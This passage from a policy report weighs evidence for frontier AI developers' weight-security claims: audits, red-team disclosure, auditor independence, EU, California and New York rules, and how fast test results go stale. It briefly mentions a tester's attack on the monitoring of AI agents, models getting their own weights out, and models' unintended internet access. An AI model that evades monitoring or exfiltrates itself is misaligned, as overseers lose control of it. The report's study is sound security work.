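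| Anthropic, February 2026 | A programme to protect weights against most non-state attackers | Ten controls, described mostly by purpose; one marked redaction | None in the appendix on weight security | Broad alignment with standards that outside auditors assess |
| Anthropic, policy of July 2026 | Will maintain or improve current protections; recommends roughly SL4 for the most dangerous models | Left to the Risk Reports | Left to the Risk Reports | Roughly yearly review of procedures |
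| Anthropic, August 2026 | Covers criminals, activists and corporate spies; says no developer can yet stop states and sophisticated insiders | Ten controls, with redacted caveats on six | A METR employee's three-week attack on the monitoring of AI agents, which found new vulnerabilities | The Trust could have requested a review of the report and had not |
| Google, April 2026 | Recommends SL2+, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model | Adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures | A recommended level is not a test result | The 2025 scoring came before this version |
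| Twelve developers, scored in 2025 | Varied; one promised to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors" | Written policies | Descriptions of tests earned partial credit | None scored above half marks for proving its measures sufficient |

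## Who checks the evidence and how long it stays valid

The details that make a red-team report convincing, such as which server the testers reached and what stopped them, would also help someone trying to steal the weights. If the developer keeps those details secret, everyone else has to trust its account of the test.

### Sharing evidence without helping a thief

One solution is to publish a summary and put the details in an annex for a regulator or a large customer. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, works roughly like this. A developer gives the EU's AI Office a report on each model, with redactions only where national security law requires them, and the public gets a summary at most. Someone who reads only the summary can't tell how good the annex is. The annexes also create a new target for attackers, because an office that holds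 every frontier developer's full report may have a list of their weaknesses in one place.

The developer can instead show everything to an assessor cleared to handle secrets and let the assessor publish a judgement. Anthropic plans something similar for outside reviews of its Risk Reports. Reviewers would see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and they would comment publicly on its redactions, including whether any redacted passage matters to a point on which they disagree with the company. Readers would then know that the passage was important, even though they couldn't see it. However, the policy asks for reviewers with expertise in evaluating dangerous AI capabilities, which is a different skill from judging whether a data centre is secure. Anthropic can split a review among specialists and should do so for weight security.

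A government tester carries out the attack itself, so it doesn't depend on anyone else's report. It may also know methods that no private firm has seen. But the agencies with the best attackers have other interests. The NSA, for example, both protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, so it might prefer not to disclose a flaw in software that other countries use.

The cheapest option is a short statement that the testers write and sign. For model M, it might read:

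> From 1 March to 24 May 2027, four of us attacked the live systems that hold model M. We started with an ordinary employee's account and the source code of the weight interface. We reached two of five flags and did not get the dummy file out. Three attempts ended because we ran out of time. We did not test the buildings or the suppliers. The developer paid us a fixed fee and approved the scope, but did not edit this statement.

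A reviewer could use this to roughly estimate the test's power. The signature shows who wrote the statement, but not that it is true. The testers could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their full report, so that a court or regulator that obtained the report years later could check that nobody had altered it.

| Method | For audits | For red-team reports |
|---|---|---|
| Summary with a confidential annex | Works well: the summary names the controls, and the annex holds the settings and samples | Risky: the annex is a guide to attacking the company |
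| Cleared assessor | Useful when the controls have secret exceptions | Works well: somebody independent reads the whole account |
| Government tester | Seldom necessary, since private auditors can check most controls | Most useful for claims about states |
| Signed statement of scope and result | Adequate for dates, systems covered and exceptions found | Works well for the basic facts, but leaves out how the attacks went |

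For most audits, a summary and an annex should be enough. A red-team report needs a signed statement to give the public the basic facts, and a cleared assessor to judge the parts that are unsafe to publish.

### Who pays, who sets the scope and who publishes

Documented controls and adversarial tests are weak evidence if the assessor wants the developer to look good. The companies that certified a faulty online shop worked for the shop, and the firm that supplied mock attackers for American nuclear plants also guarded about half of those plants.

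The Code defines an independent outside party as one that doesn't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through management, and whose conclusions the developer doesn't control. A single fee needn't make a firm dependent, but a firm that earned half its income from one developer would surely fail this test. Anthropic's policy is stricter in that a reviewer's success shouldn't depend entirely on work from Anthropic "and similar companies", since a firm that offends one developer may lose business from the others. The policy also rules out reviewers with close personal relationships at the company. Anthropic's rules cover reviewers of its Risk Reports, but not the penetration testers who attack its systems.

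Developers can pay for testing without making the testers lenient. A developer could pay testers a bonus for every flag they reach, or a regulator could choose the testers and bill the developer.

Letting the developer decide what an auditor examines may do more harm than letting the developer pay the auditor, because even an honest auditor can't report on a server that nobody has mentioned. An outsider should therefore see what the developer left out of an assessment and why.

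A developer that chooses which test reports to publish can mislead readers even when every report is accurate. Suppose it hires three teams, each with an independent 60 per cent chance of finding a route to the weights if one exists, and publishes only a report from a team that failed. If there is a route, the chance that at least one team misses it is 1 − 0.6³, or 78 per cent. A reader who knew this and had put the chance of a route at 50 per cent would lower it only to 44 per cent after seeing the report. If the developer had hired one team and promised to publish the result either way, the same reader would lower it to 29 per cent. A developer can register each test with an outsider before it starts, so that readers know how many tests there were.

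### How other industries check

The seven American compliance regimes that Mitch and colleagues compared use four main methods to verify that companies follow their rules, often in combination, and the study describes problems with each. (One of its tables lists eight regimes.)

| Method | Example | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Defence contractors vouched for their own security | Audits in 2019 found that some didn't require a second proof of identity at login and protected sensitive information poorly |
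| Reports and spot checks | Health organisations report breaches, and officials investigate some of them | The number of investigators fell to 60 at one point, for more than a million organisations |
| Automated scans | Scanners look for flaws in systems that handle payment cards | Some scanners missed known flaws, and insecure systems got certificates |
| Audits and inspections | Assessors examine cloud services for federal agencies | Delays led some agencies to use services without certification |

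Self-certification has the worst record. When American health officials began auditing a sample of organisations that had assessed themselves, they found widespread non-compliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards.

One advantage for AI regulators is that there are few frontier developers. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, and they wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. By comparison, when the American health regulator was down to 60 investigators, each had more than 16,000 organisations to cover.

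Close contact between regulators and companies can also make assessments less independent. Mitch and colleagues found that auditors often advise companies on how to meet the rules, which they regard as mostly helpful. This is probably true for a small clinic, but an assessor who has helped an AI developer design its controls will later be assessing their own work.

The study goes on to sketch three possible regimes for AI:

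- **SAFE-AI:** Congress requires developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, and a government institute enforces them.
- **SecureAI:** Developers need authorisation before federal agencies can use their models.
- **FASSO:** An industry consortium certifies developers that choose to join.

The second and third rely on vulnerability scans and periodic audits by outside assessors, so they would produce much more evidence about controls than about determined attacks. Only SAFE-AI includes independent government penetration tests. Teams from the NSA or CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, could run them and report the results to the regulator. Developers would also report serious security incidents within 72 hours and summarise lesser ones every quarter. Fines for critical violations would start at $10 million and be capped at a fixed share of revenue, such as 2 per cent.

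In the study's example, the strictest tier covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That threshold is convenient but a poor guide to danger, because better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computing. A developer whose model falls just below the threshold would face yearly audits but would not be required to undergo a test attack by the government.

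Mitch and colleagues rate SAFE-AI highest for security and likely compliance, but also expect it to burden the industry most. Those ratings are judgements, and few of the people interviewed for the study currently worked at AI labs. Government tests wouldn't settle whether model weights are secure against leading states, because the Defense Department's own red teams couldn't routinely imitate attacks by such states.

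### What the law asks for

Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit of a developer's security, and the EU Code calls for outside reviews only in some circumstances. The table compares the Code with California's SB 53, using the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA's collection of AI laws and policies.

| Kind of evidence | EU Code | California's SB 53 |
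|---|---|---|
| Security claim | A goal that names the attackers | A description of how the developer protects unreleased weights |
| Controls | A register of copies, encryption, a check at least every six months of who and what may reach the weights, and other listed measures or equivalents | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| Attacks | Frequent red-teaming "as appropriate", bug bounties and integrity tests of staff | No required test |
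| Outside review | Regular independent reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate" | A description of how the developer uses third parties |
| Access to the full version | The AI Office | The developer, which must keep redacted passages for five years |

The Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show in some other way that it complies with the EU's AI Act. In July 2025, artificialintelligenceact.eu listed 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement.

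The Code's strongest feature is the goal it requires developers to set. That goal must cover outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million, which matches the criminal half of RAND's OC3 almost exactly. It must also cover insiders, and the Code's examples include senior managers and senior researchers. Anthropic's security standard leaves out everyone with access to the weights, and a developer that did the same would need a broader goal to follow the Code.

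The Code is much weaker on outside review, because a frontier developer can easily decide that its own experts are good enough. It also doesn't specify how long red-teaming should last or what access the testers should start with. If a developer gets an outside security review, it must include any available report in its submission to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows.

SB 53 relies mainly on publication. A frontier developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a framework and comply with it. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a developer could comply fully with a weak framework. It does ban materially false or misleading statements about the framework, except reasonable ones made in good faith, so a published promise is somewhat better evidence than an ordinary website statement. The developer may redact details to protect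 trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe and justify what it removes, as far as those concerns allow.

SB 53 also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it has the same weakness as SAFE-AI's strictest tier.

The Code calls for developers to report a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning that their model was involved. Under SB 53, however, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or some catastrophic harm. A developer could therefore lose its best model to a foreign intelligence service and have no duty under that law to report it. This makes the absence of reported thefts in California weak evidence that none has occurred.

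New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, required a yearly independent audit of each large developer's safety and security protocol. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the developer would have had to publish a redacted summary and send a report to state officials. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended law dropped the audit requirement, along with a ban on releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

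The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The new version closely resembles California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists the same two topics for a developer's framework: how it secures unreleased weights and how it uses third parties. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's working group on AI had recommended third-party audits. Neither state's final law includes them. The New York audit would have checked whether developers followed their own protocols. That wouldn't have shown that attackers would fail, but it would have given the public an outside check that it now lacks.

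The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and intended to help create a global standard for baseline security. Compliance with a baseline would be weak evidence that model M's weights are secure against the ten criminals in the claim.

### How quickly evidence goes out of date

An audit covers a past period, and a test covers a system as it was on particular days. The claim about model M concerns 2027, so if the audit period ended in September 2026, readers have to assume that nothing important has changed since. Companies often fill such a gap with a "bridge letter", in which managers state that they know of no material changes to the controls, but this is again only the company's own statement.

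A simple model shows how fast a test can lose its value. Suppose a failed attack has lowered the chance of an open route to the weights to 29 per cent, as in the earlier example. Suppose also that each month there is a chance *h* that a change to the system or a new attack opens a route where there was none. If *p* is the chance of a route just after the test, the chance after *t* months is:

1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *h*)ᵗ

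| Time since the test | Chance of a route, *h* = 5% | Chance of a route, *h* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 29% |
| 3 months | 39% | 48% |
| 6 months | 47% | 62% |
| 12 months | 61% | 80% |
| 36 months | 89% | 98% |

At 5 per cent a month, the reviewer's estimate of the chance rises back to its pre-test level of 50 per cent after seven months. At 10 per cent, this takes just over three months. These monthly rates are invented, and the calculation ignores repairs, which would slow the rise.

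Many official intervals are longer than that. The EU's DORA rules require threat-led tests of large financial firms only every three years. SB 53 requires developers to review their frameworks once a year, and the EU Code has a similar yearly assessment.

For a developer's most capable models, the Code also requires an updated report every six months. The developer can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, which makes little sense for security, because thieves may have improved in the meantime. It must still update the report if it has reason to think its justification no longer holds. Anthropic promises a new Risk Report every three to six months. Even a new report can rely on old evidence, so readers also need the dates of the audits and tests behind it.

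Lbath and colleagues found that the number of published software flaws had more than doubled in a year, which makes long intervals harder to defend. Suppose researchers used to publish 12 serious flaws a year in the software around model M, and the developer took a month to fix each one. On average, one published flaw was open at any time. If the number doubles to 24 and the developer still takes a month, two are open on average. To get back to one, the developer would have to fix each flaw in about two weeks. An auditor who confirmed that the developer met a one-month deadline would be right in both years, even though exposure had doubled in the second.

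The surge also deprives states of some of the flaws they were saving, but it puts developers that repair flaws slowly at serious risk, because criminals can read the published records too.

Standards can also go out of date. Mitch and colleagues cite a review that found American officials hadn't reviewed or updated their cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than a decade. The legal authority for the scheme expired in 2023. A plant could have followed the guidance fully and still been unprepared for recent attacks.

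### Events that should reopen a claim

A fixed schedule can't account for every change, so a developer should also list the events that would make it re-examine its claim. The Code requires part of this, since the report on each model must describe the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, has more specific triggers. The developer re-evaluates a model each time its effective computing power doubles, and before it gives the model new tools or lets new teams use it. These checks concern what the model can do, but the arrival of a new team is also a good moment to ask who can reach the weights. For weight security, the list might look like this:

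| Event | What it puts in doubt | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new data centre | The register of copies, the physical defences and any cap on total outgoing data | Inspect and attack the site before the weights arrive |
| A new cloud provider or other partner | The list of people who can reach the weights | Obtain evidence about the partner's controls and test the connection |
| A new class of attack tool | Every earlier failure by testers who didn't have it | Repeat the most important tests with the tool |
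| A more capable model | The choice of attacker, since more people will want the weights, and the limits on what the model can do itself | Reconsider the claim and test whether the model can get its own weights out |
| A better compression method | The size of the smallest useful copy | Recalculate how much data can safely leave |
| A change to a system that several defences share | The assumption that they won't fail together | Test each defence alone again |
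| A serious incident or near miss, even at another company | Any assumption that the incident contradicts | Look for the same fault |

The last row matters because developers build similar systems and make similar mistakes. Anthropic discovered its models' unintended internet access only after failures at OpenAI prompted it to search old records. The Code also treats incidents involving similar models as grounds for updating a report.

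The Code's security duties don't apply at all to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, so a developer may eventually be able to stop defending an old model.

After most events, the developer needs to gather only part of the evidence again. A new data centre doesn't affect what testers learned about the old one, and the developer can keep the weights out of the new building until it has tested the defences there. A new attack tool is harder to deal with, because criminals may start using it before the developer has arranged a test. If the 5 per cent figure for model M is based on test attacks by people who lacked the tool, the developer should withdraw the figure until it has repeated those attacks with the tool.
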